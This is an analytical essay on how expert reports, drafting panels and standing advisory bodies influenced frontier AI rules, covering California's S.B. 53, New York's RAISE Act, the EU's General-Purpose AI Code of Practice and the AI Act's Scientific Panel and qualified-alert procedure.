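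The group published its conclusions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie. All 23 contributors had affiliations at Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie, 14 of them at Stanford, and none listed a company. The 24 named reviewers of the draft were more varied. They included Bengio; Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who had also supported S.B. 1047; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known sceptic of extreme AI risk.

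Anyone could comment on the draft from 18 March to 8 April 2025 through an online form with five broad, optional questions. The group received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, business and non-profit organisations. In the final text, it sorted the criticisms by subject and listed the changes it had made to each chapter. Some commenters called computing thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the draft to reject them more firmly. The group strengthened its warning against relying on computing power alone. It also added material on whistleblowers who are not employees and on constitutional limits to forced disclosure.

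A congressional office doesn't have to publish any of this. But the group had promised respondents anonymity, so readers can't tell whether a developer or a university asked for a particular change. The group also said it disagreed with many of the criticisms but seldom explained why.

The group based its account of capabilities and risks mainly on the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chaired, with 96 experts, and on documents that developers publish about their models. It ran no experiments. Some of the evidence appeared between the draft and final versions of the group's report. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. For company practices, the group used the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Developers scored an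 average of 31 percent for disclosing measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for disclosing information about a model's effects after release.

The rest of the group's evidence was historical. Tobacco companies funded public doubt about the dangers of smoking while they had private research on those dangers, and oil companies did much the same with climate forecasts. The designers of the early internet left security weaknesses that were later very hard to remove. The group based its motto, "trust but verify", and its argument for acting early on these cases. Some commenters objected that AI developers had been far more open than tobacco companies, and the group itself cautioned that the developers' motives might differ. The analogies are good evidence that a company may hide what it knows, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous frontier models are.

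Bommasani and colleagues disclose in a footnote that some contributors had also helped write a federal advisory committee's 2023 recommendation on incident reporting, one of the group's main proposals. The group may well have been right to repeat it, but the proposal did not come to California from a new source.

The group declined to argue for or against any bill, and it did not set a computing threshold, a reporting deadline or a penalty. It left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, and it deliberately avoided discussing how to enforce whistleblower protections. These omissions made the report easy for people with different views to accept. They also let legislators honestly claim to follow the report while making all the contested choices themselves.

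### From the report to S.B. 53

At the beginning of June 2025, S.B. 53 was a small bill. In *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk at an AI conference, New York assembly member Alex Bores described it as almost entirely about whistleblowers, plus a plan for a public computing cluster. The California Senate had passed that version 37–0. On 8 July, three weeks after the working group finished, Wiener amended the bill to require published safety protocols, a transparency report for each new model, and incident reports.

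The July bill's opening findings repeat several sentences from the summary of the working group's report almost word for word. The group had described "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments, but the corresponding finding in the bill omits third-party evaluations.

Bennett, who prepared the analysis for the Assembly's privacy committee, compared the bill with the report and pointed out that the bill lacked a key element, independent assessment. Wiener agreed to add yearly audits, delayed until 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Bennett took the concern about the industry's size from comments the working group had collected. Advisers can therefore affect a bill without meeting its author if a staff member reads their report closely.

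SB 53 lost its audit provisions before the final votes, as a comparison of Bennett's July analysis with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) shows.

| Subject | Working group (June) | S.B. 53 after the July amendments | S.B. 53 in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders before release | Disclose testers' access, payment and any limits on what they may say | Disclose testers' access, independence and any limits on them | Disclose the extent of outsiders' involvement |
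| Risks from models used inside the company | Oversee internal use as well as released models | Publish risk assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Stolen model weights | No specific rule | Report every theft | Report a theft that causes death or injury |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting contractors | Protect employees and contractors | Protect employees responsible for safety risks |
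| Independent checks | Third-party risk assessment is "essential" | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits |

#### Transparency

The working group's influence is easiest to trace in the wording on outside testing. The group wanted the public to know the "time and depth of pre-deployment access" that testers received, and the July bill required developers to disclose the "time and extent" of that access. By September, the bill required large developers to summarise only how far third-party evaluators had been involved. Readers might learn from such a summary that an outside laboratory tested a model, but not that the laboratory had three days or that the developer restricted what it could publish.

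The working group named five areas where developers should disclose more. S.B. 53 covers three of them: safety practices, security practices and testing before release. It requires little disclosure about how developers acquire their training data, which an earlier California law partly covers, or about what happens once a model is in wide use.

#### Incident reporting

The working group recommended a system that "combines mandatory developer reporting with voluntary user reporting", and S.B. 53 creates one. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, members of the public may report them, and the office publishes a yearly summary without names. The 15-day deadline for developers' reports and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger did not come from the working group. The committee added the 24-hour rule in July after comparing the bill with New York's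 72-hour rule.

Legislators who wanted fewer reports could still cite the experts, because the group had advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that officials would not be overwhelmed by trivial cases. But the group had also praised reporting systems in other industries for catching near misses. The theft of a model's weights is something close to a near miss, and under the September text the developer does not have to report it until someone is hurt.

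#### Whistleblower protection

Many existing whistleblower laws protect employees only if they report a violation of the law. The working group suggested going further, since a company could release a dangerous model without breaking any law. S.B. 53 therefore covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. But it protects fewer people than the July version of the bill, which included contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that excluding contractors would leave outside testers and auditors without protection. The change did not contradict any firm recommendation from the working group, which had called the coverage of contractors a central question and described both its benefits and its drawbacks.

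#### Third-party assessment

S.B. 53 departs furthest from the working group's advice on outside evaluation. The group argued that developers alone cannot fully understand their models' risks, and that outside evaluators are numerous, varied and independent. It also discussed a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, whom companies can now ban from their services for probing a model's weaknesses. The committee's summary of the September bill includes no safe harbour and no audit requirement. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for those assessments.

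The July audits would have only partly met the recommendation. An auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge. The working group was mostly interested in having outsiders test the model itself. A developer with a weak protocol could have passed the audit and still released a model that no independent researcher had examined.

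### How much the report explains

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that S.B. 53 adopted key elements of the working group's report. The dates, the borrowed sentences and Wiener's own statement to the committee support this. But Wiener had a good reason to credit the governor's experts, because the governor could veto the bill. Most of the ideas were also older than the report. S.B. 1047 had included safety protocols, audits, whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster. Bills in Illinois and New York had also proposed published safety protocols with yearly outside audits, as Bommasani and colleagues noted.

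A better test of the report's influence is where its advice differed from what the bill's opponents wanted. If the report had been the main influence, outside assessment should have survived and size-based exemptions should have been hard to justify. Instead, the bill lost outside assessment and gained a size-based exemption. The group had called general thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable", since a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model. Yet in July the committee added a test of $100 million in yearly revenue, a figure that Bennett traced to Anthropic's proposed framework. The figure rose to $500 million in September. Bennett presented the original test as a response to the group's criticism of computing thresholds. This was a selective reading, although the group had accepted that revenue could serve if the aim was to spare start-ups. Smaller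 frontier developers still have some duties, including incident reports.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the September cuts were meant "to address opposition concerns". The cuts also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced the attorney general's power to update the law's coverage with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, still opposed the bill, and three other business groups wanted further amendments. The report thus explains much of what Wiener added in July, but industry pressure better explains his September cuts.

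It is harder to tell whether the report persuaded Newsom to sign. His veto message criticised S.B. 1047 for covering only the largest models. S.B. 53 does no more to meet that objection, since it has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties. But it placed a far lighter burden on developers, with no state board, no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no shutdown requirement. That lighter burden is a strong explanation for his signature, whether or not the report influenced him.

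Politics had also changed since the previous year. Anthropic supported S.B. 53, and in its letter to the committee it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It added that leading developers already followed most of the practices the bill would require. The US Senate had voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which removed the most immediate threat to any new state statute. Even so, the bill lost some of its early unanimous support, and the state Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan.

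S.B. 813, another California bill of 2025, suggests that a lighter approach could win over critics. The bill, from state senator Jerry McNerney, proposed voluntary testing of AI models. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* describes an open letter supporting it from AI scholars and other experts. Some of them, including Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, had opposed S.B. 1047, while others had stayed out of that debate. Fathom, a non-profit organisation that co-sponsored S.B. 813, published the letter, so the signatories are not a representative sample of the field. The letter does show that some experts who rejected one safety bill would accept another. In 2024 they had objected to particular duties, so a legislator would have been wrong to treat their opposition as a judgement on the risks.

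The report most likely gave Wiener a reason to expand his bill, wording to use, and some protection from the charge that he was reviving S.B. 1047. It probably also made the bill easier to sign. It did not determine which duties stayed in the bill, and could hardly have done so, because it avoided ranking its principles or attaching numbers to them.

### New York's technical legislator

New York had no comparable commission. Bores, who led the RAISE Act in the Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at the data company Palantir. He could judge technical proposals himself, so he could use experts mainly to build support.

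Bores spoke less than two weeks before the New York Senate's session was due to end on 12 June 2025. He said his bill would require developers to write a safety plan, have a third party of their choice audit it, disclose critical safety incidents, and refrain from firing employees or contractors who raised the alarm about serious risks. The bill would cover companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and exempt universities. He then asked every organisation in the audience that worked on AI to send the legislature a memo of support explaining its expertise and why it wanted state rules.

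Such a memo takes far less work than a commissioned report, and Bores thought it could matter more than people expected. He said most state legislators answer their own phones and email and hear from few constituents on any bill. Large companies were opposing his bill in private while their trade associations opposed it in public. A few dozen messages from researchers could therefore change a legislator's impression of expert opinion. The messages would be poor evidence of what researchers thought about the bill's details, because Bores asked for support for the whole text, and he said he did not agree with all of it himself.

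California's experts still had some influence on New York. Bores quoted the working group's draft to argue that the chance to make policy would not last indefinitely. He also told the audience that a Massachusetts senator had introduced a nearly exact copy of S.B. 1047, and he credited people in the room with helping an Illinois bill on safety plans that narrowly failed that year. A state that copies another's bill, perhaps without the original advisers knowing, also adopts their advice, including any mistakes.

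New York's RAISE Act needed outside review even though its author had technical training, because the bill's tier for distilled models was flawed. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with an audit duty and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

As in California, the governor made the final decision. By the time Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December, New York had dropped that tier and adopted California's thresholds. RAISE was written by a legislator who understood the technology, while California's bill followed a panel of academics, but the two ended up with much the same coverage and both lost their audit requirements. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

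## What happens when experts draft the rules themselves?

In California and New York, legislators and governors decided which of the experts' proposals became law. In the EU, thirteen independent experts wrote the entire Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They could not put it into force themselves, so they needed developers to sign it and public authorities to approve it.

Alexander Peukert, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt who co-wrote the Code's copyright rules, later published the most detailed account of the process in an academic article. Because he took part in the work, his claims about the drafters' independence call for some caution. His legal reasoning is easier to check because the statute and the drafts are public.

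### Why the AI Act left the detail to a code

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 without rules for general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators wanted some. The Council, where member states' governments meet, suggested extending the Act's rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI through a later Commission decision. The European Parliament preferred to write duties for these models into the statute, and neither body asked for a code of practice.

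Negotiators added codes to the Act in closed talks over its final text, which left no public record. Peukert traces the idea to an unofficial paper of November 2023, in which France, Germany and Italy opposed untested rules for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. If he is right, governments that wanted lighter rules suggested the kind of code that experts later used to require outside evaluation of frontier models.

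There was also a practical case for a code. Detailed testing rules in a statute would soon have gone out of date, and statutes are slow to amend. The EU usually settles such details through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write by consensus. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not requested one when Peukert wrote his article. The Act therefore treats a code as a stopgap until a standard is available, and allowed only nine months to write the first code.

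### What signing does

Signing the Code gives a developer weaker protection than following a harmonised standard, which creates a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission can still decide, on the facts of a case, that a signatory has broken the law.

Signing still has practical advantages. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission promised to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, which should mean less paperwork for them. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Fines became possible on 2 August 2026, and the Commission may reduce a fine for a developer that has followed the Code. A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal duties, but it must show how it meets them without the Code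 and can expect more requests for information.

The Act also gave developers a reason to help finish the Code. If the process failed, or if the AI Office judged the result inadequate, the Commission could write its own common rules, which might be stricter.

The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act, which is formally correct because signing is voluntary. But a company that refuses to sign must work out for itself what the Commission will accept, so many companies will find it safer to adopt the experts' wording even where the Act would allow something else.

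### How the AI Office chose the authors

The European AI Office advertised for chairs and vice-chairs in July 2024. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) was open to academics and other independent experts who knew one of the Code's subjects, could manage a large drafting process, and had no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. Applicants sent a CV and declared any interests related to the Code. The role was unpaid. The AI Office described the main task as synthesising other people's submissions, which understated the role, since the chairs ended up as the named authors.

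While the AI Office was choosing, an opinion piece in Euronews (2024) called for strong EU representation and for well-known experts from elsewhere, whose presence might make foreign companies more willing to accept the result. Most of the 13 people chosen worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa.

The AI Office divided the work among four groups. In the first draft, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) signed as their chairs, and eight vice-chairs made up the rest of the 13:

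- Working Group 1, on transparency and copyright: Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert;
- Working Group 2, on identifying and assessing systemic risks, including by testing models: Matthias Samwald;
- Working Group 3, on reducing those risks, including through cybersecurity: Yoshua Bengio;
- Working Group 4, on how developers manage risk internally and report incidents: Marietje Schaake.

The AI Office had also planned to give one chair the job of coordinating the groups and combining their drafts. It never appointed one.

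Nearly 1,000 participants joined the plenary, the assembly of everyone the AI Office had admitted. Companies had to do business in the EU or plan to. Civil society groups had to have a presence there already and represent the people they spoke for. Academics and expert organisations could join from anywhere if they showed relevant expertise. An American developer planning to enter the European market could therefore join, but an American advocacy group could join only if it qualified as an expert organisation.

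### One round of drafting

The experts based the first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on a workshop with developers and 427 responses to a public consultation. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records each step of the next round, which took place in November and December 2024.

The working groups met online in the week of 18 November. Participants could comment aloud and question the chairs. Only a few people could speak at a meeting of this size, so the chairs also used interactive polls to get a rough idea of what the others thought. The chairs did not have to follow the results. The plenary then heard a summary of each group's discussion.

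Participants also sent 354 written submissions on the first draft through an online platform. For most participants, this was the only way to argue at length for particular wording.

Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and the AI Office promised to share the minutes with every participant. The AI Office justified the separate sessions in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to developers.

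The chairs then presented the draft to national experts from the 27 member states on 27 November. On 10 December they outlined their work to the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, and the next day they spoke to a working group of the European Parliament. The AI Office gave the chairs legal advice throughout, sometimes with help from other Commission departments such as the copyright unit.

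On 19 December the chairs published their redraft, which had grown from 36 pages to 66. They had reorganised it around commitments, each with specific measures and some early examples of indicators for judging whether a developer had carried them out. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they acknowledged that, besides the submissions, they had used research on AI governance, industry practice and the EU's earlier code on disinformation. In a separate box, the AI Office suggested that the chairs' material on the meaning of systemic risk might belong in official guidelines instead. The box gave outsiders an unusually clear view of a disagreement between the officials and the chairs about what the Code should cover.

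The chairs could also meet people individually. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries between November 2024 and June 2025, some of them conference talks. Peukert discussed drafts with OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, with copyright scholars, and with copyright owners such as Getty Images. In the last week of June he discussed the final version with the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland, about two weeks before the public saw it. The entries give little more than a date, a name and the draft under discussion, so they don't show what anyone asked for.

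Over the whole process, the Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

### From one document to three chapters

The four working groups matched the structure of the AI Act poorly. Working Group 1 covered both transparency and copyright, although the Act treats them differently. For example, a developer that releases its model openly can be exempt from the documentation rules but still needs a copyright policy. The other three groups divided duties on systemic risk that the Act sets out in a single article.

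The experts corrected this gradually. Their first draft was a single document with separate sets of measures for transparency and copyright, a list of systemic risks, and a section on dealing with those risks. In the second draft, they merged the two parts on systemic risk. The third draft had four documents. One contained the preamble and all 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk. The other three covered transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

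By then the authors were writing in different styles. The transparency group had produced a form for developers to fill in. Peukert and his copyright co-author, both law professors, wrote in dense legal prose. The safety section ran to 61 pages and included drawings, a glossary and a recommendation to the AI Office about future reviews. The final version dropped the common document, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the result as "three separately authored chapters". Peukert thinks the lack of a coordinating chair contributed to the separation.

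The separation raised a legal question, because if the Code is a single document, a developer that accepts only part of it may not be able to rely on it at all. The Act lets the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model leave out the safety commitments, but it does not mention a developer that wants only those. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter, and the Commission accepted this. xAI must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

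Peukert concludes that there are now three codes in practice. He doubts that a court will examine this, because companies benefit from choosing among them and the Commission lets them. The drafters' decision to work separately thus helped give developers an option the Act does not clearly provide.

### Who held which power

| Actor | Power over the Code | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Wrote the drafts and the final text | Could not give the text legal force |
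| AI Office | Chose the chairs, ran the process and gave legal advice | Did not have the last word on the wording |
| Developers | Could sign, refuse, or sign some chapters | Had to obey the AI Act in any case |
| Other participants | Could comment in writing and at meetings | Had no vote and nothing to sign |
| AI Board | Assessed whether the finished Code was adequate | Began its work after drafting had started |
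| European Parliament | Heard from the chairs in each round | Had no formal role |

The chairs had unusual freedom. Under EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the affected companies or their associations prepare codes of conduct. Peukert knows of no other EU instrument short of legislation that independent experts have drafted in this way. The AI Office had told participants to aim for consensus, but according to Peukert, the chairs could adopt rules that most participants rejected, and they did. The AI Act barely provides for this role, since it mentions independent experts only among the groups that may "support the process".

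Developers must publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. The Act lists this summary among the subjects for a code, but the AI Office wrote the template itself, after presenting its preliminary ideas to the participants once and inviting written comments. Every developer must use the template, including those that refuse to sign the Code. The experts could draft only voluntary commitments on this subject.

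The AI Office also selected the authors, advised them, and then helped to judge their work. Rejecting the Code would have been awkward, because the developers' duties were about to begin and no alternative was ready, so the Office's approval is weak evidence that the text was good. The AI Board's separate assessment provided some check, but Peukert found that member states had contributed little to the fast drafting because they could not keep up.

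A 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, objected that no legal rules of procedure governed the drafting, that the European Parliament had no input, and that member states had no oversight. The claim about Parliament is hard to accept as written, since the chairs presented their work to its members at meetings in December 2024. The complaint about member states is more persuasive, because national experts could listen and comment, but this gave them no control over the text. The criticism about procedure is the strongest, because the Act contains almost nothing on how a code's drafters should be chosen or how they should decide between conflicting comments.

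### How the Code gained legal effect

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission announced that it had "received" a Code of Practice "developed by 13 independent experts" (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The AI Act lets developers rely on an "approved" code, but at the time it did not make clear which of two procedures counted as approval. The AI Office and the AI Board could assess a code as adequate. Separately, the Commission could give the code "general validity" throughout the EU by adopting an implementing act, which is a binding decision on how to apply a statute.

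The Commission's statements had been inconsistent. Eight days after the Code appeared, the Commission stated in its guidelines that a positive adequacy assessment was enough. The Commission and the AI Board each published a positive assessment on 1 August, the day before the duties began. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, reports that the Commission left open the possibility of changing the Code later.

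Peukert agrees with this reading and argues that the assessment made the Code part of EU law. He thinks general validity would have had a far greater effect, making the Code the only way to show compliance, even for a company that had refused to sign.

The European Union rewrote the relevant paragraph in July 2026, after his article. The new text no longer mentions general validity. It also makes the Commission responsible for assessing adequacy, although the Commission must take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. Member states took part in assessing the first Code, but their formal role for later ones is advisory.

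### Why responsibility is hard to assign

Peukert's main argument is that the process gave the Code broad support but left nobody clearly responsible for it. He begins with the three steps the Code had to pass. The chairs controlled the drafting, the developers decided whether to sign, and the Commission and the AI Board decided whether to approve. None of them could produce a working Code alone, so each had to consider what the others would accept.

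Formally, the chairs proposed a text and everyone else then responded to it. Peukert believes that most of the compromises had already been made before the text was published. He thinks the published version reflected what the chairs, the main developers and the authorities would each accept, because signing and approval could not otherwise have been completed within about three weeks.

He concludes that the Code has fairly solid "input legitimacy", the authority that rules gain when the people affected help make them. He gives the most weight to the favourable assessments by the Commission and the AI Board. But nobody formally voted on the text, and nobody controlled the drafting, the approval and the signing together. If a clause turns out badly, the drafters can say that the authorities approved it, the Commission can say that independent experts wrote it, and the developers can say that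 they only signed what was offered. Outside groups also helped write S.B. 53, but California's legislators voted on it by name and Newsom signed it.

The speed of approval is weaker evidence than Peukert suggests. Everyone faced a 2 August deadline, and a developer may have signed a text it disliked because it needed a safe way to comply. Some developers also found all or part of the final version unacceptable.

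His account of participation is also less reassuring than the totals. If the chairs overruled most participants on some points but respected the limits set by large developers and the Commission, those developers and the Commission could block a rule, while everyone else could only try to persuade. More submissions would not have changed that. They could still have improved the text, since a charity or university may spot a mistake others have missed, but the number of submissions is not good evidence of consent.

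His conclusion about responsibility is more convincing, though it needs some qualification. The chairs' names are on the chapters, so the public knows more about who wrote the Code than about who wrote most bills in Congress. The Commission must also answer to the European Parliament for its decision to approve the text. But no one is required to explain why the Code includes a particular commitment and leaves out others.

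Each chair signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, five years after publication, unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Peukert therefore relied on public documents and his general experience. He can describe who had power, but he may not reveal who used it to get a particular rule added or removed.

Confidentiality may have encouraged companies and officials to speak frankly, but it also makes Peukert's claims hard to test. Only the AI Office, one of the main participants, can grant exceptions to it. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so it should complete two reviews before the authors can freely explain their choices.

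### Who signed the Code

Peukert counts 26 companies that accepted the invitation to sign, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The Commission does not explain the difference.

Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused, even though it had discussed the second draft with Peukert in January 2025. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories, although Peukert had presented the third draft to Alibaba.

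A company can sign the Code without agreeing with it, as long as it prefers the Code to the alternatives. The Code's effect on how developers test and secure their models will matter more than the signatures, and the Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026.

Companies and officials have begun to work out what the experts' wording requires. They meet in a forum chaired by the AI Office. Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026) dates the forum's announcement to February 2026. At its fourth meeting, in July, signatories and officials discussed how to carry out measures on safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Such discussions can settle what a vague commitment means in practice without changing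 the text.

### A second code by the same method

The Commission has used the method again, for the AI Act's rules on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The chairs and vice-chairs of two working groups presented the European Commission's *First Draft of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025). Six independent experts wrote the final version, which appeared in June 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Morais Leitão reports that the Commission and the AI Board approved it the following month.

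This time the AI Office formed only two groups, matching the division in the AI Act. One wrote rules for companies that build generative AI systems, and the other for organisations that use them to publish deepfakes or text. The experts therefore avoided the reorganisation that took up much of the first Code's drafting.

Nearly 200 organisations, including Meta, had signed by 31 July, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026). The European Commission reported that about half were small and recent companies. Meta's signature suggests that it does not object to every code written by experts. But labelling a fake image is a much smaller commitment than letting outsiders evaluate a frontier model, and the labelling rules also apply to many more organisations. The large number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that developers would accept stricter safety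 rules from independent authors.

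## How do standing expert panels and government institutes advise?

The AI Office had to recruit people to write the Code before work could start. A standing panel or institute already has members, rules and a secretariat when a question comes up. But someone has to set it up in time, and the EU took almost a year to choose the members of its main expert panel on AI.

Few of these bodies work directly for legislators. The EU's Scientific Panel advises the officials who enforce the AI Act, the UK's AI Security Institute is part of a ministry, and two international groups write for governments in general. Legislators usually get these bodies' advice from published reports or from officials.

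### The EU's Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. The experts help develop tests, advise on which models carry systemic risk, and can formally warn the AI Office about a model. They can also help national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. The European Parliament cannot assign the panel work, so its members have no direct right to the panel's help if they want to amend the Act.

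The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's detailed rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. For an ordinary task, the Commission consults the panel's chair and may appoint one member as rapporteur, to lead the work, and two others as contributors. These three receive a fee if the AI Office requested the task. The AI Office, which requests many of the panel's tasks, also supplies much of its staff, because it runs the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

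### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience and expertise in subjects such as model evaluation, cybersecurity or the measurement of computing power. Each EU member state, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three nationals on the panel. The Commission can depart from this if a country has no qualified applicant or if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. People from these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

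*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) criticized the quotas before the Commission chose anyone. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, blamed the quotas on the member states, which had to approve the regulation and used that power to press for national seats. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use its exception and look for people who had tested such models outside the companies that build them.

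The European Commission filled nearly all the national seats anyway, listing members from all 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway, but none from Liechtenstein. Eleven members come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. But Zenner also got some of the testers he wanted. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and both organisations test models for dangerous behaviour. It's unclear from the list whether the quotas kept out stronger candidates, because it leaves out unsuccessful applicants.

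During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The secretariat publishes the declarations with the members' CVs. Members sit as individuals and cannot send a substitute.

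Several panel members helped write the Code, including Bengio and Samwald as chairs and Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard as vice-chairs. They may have to advise on whether a developer has kept commitments they drafted. They know what the Code was meant to achieve, but they are unlikely to be its harshest critics. According to the University of Cambridge, five people on the panel are current or former members of a single research centre, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

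### How the Advisory Forum differs

The AI Act also sets up an Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act, including technical standards and practical problems with compliance. The Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. Five public bodies and standards organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, have permanent places.

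Members of the Scientific Panel speak only for themselves, while the Forum brings together organisations with interests to represent. The University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) reports that Finck, a law professor, joined the Panel in her own name, and that the university's institute for AI and law joined the Forum and chose a colleague to represent it.

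In November 2026 the AI Act Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The commercial co-chair works for a Portuguese data company and the non-commercial co-chair works for a digital rights group. The AI Office asked members to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. A forum like this can tell officials how a rule would affect a small company or a vulnerable user, but it has no power to issue a formal alert about a model.

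ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* counts 36 members that represent registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total. ECNL, itself a non-profit, considers this too few. If the Forum publishes only what most members support, the larger groups will have more influence over its opinions, but a well-argued minority can still inform the Commission if disagreements are reported separately.

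### How a qualified alert works

The Scientific Panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that the AI Office has to consider. The procedure has six steps.

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They may do so at any time and don't need a request from the AI Office. They must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, such as the computing threshold.
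2. They gather evidence. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside groups. A rapporteur can also ask the AI Office to obtain documents from the developer, but needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members.
3. They write the alert. The European Commission's *Article 90*, an online copy of the provision, requires a contact at the developer, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel thinks relevant.
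4. The panel votes. A simple majority of all members must agree, which means 31 people when every seat is full.
5. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act or to close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only once it has received the answer.
6. If the AI Office acts, it first informs the AI Board. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model, or request measures from the developer, which may include withdrawing the model from the market. Three panel members advise on what to do.

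The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so it can warn the AI Office before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. It may still struggle to gather enough evidence to convince 31 members. Few of them will specialise in the risk, and the others will have to rely on the colleagues who wrote the alert.

Access to a developer's documents is a bigger difficulty. The regulation lets only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission or the secretariat request them, so members who start an alert may need help from officials before they can seek the evidence. The rapporteur must also show that the task would be impossible without the documents. If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see them, so most of the members who vote will not have read the main evidence. These limits protect trade secrets, but because of them the panel will probably base its alerts mostly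 on published research.

The AI Office must explain a refusal to obtain documents, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it closed an alert. The regulation also requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be published, except for confidential material, but does not specifically mention alerts. Legislators might therefore never learn that a majority of the panel had raised an alert and that officials had decided to do nothing.

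### What the panel has done so far

The European Commission accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026. By then, the Act's duties for general-purpose models had been in force for ten months, and the AI Office had worked all that time without the body meant to warn it about systemic risks.

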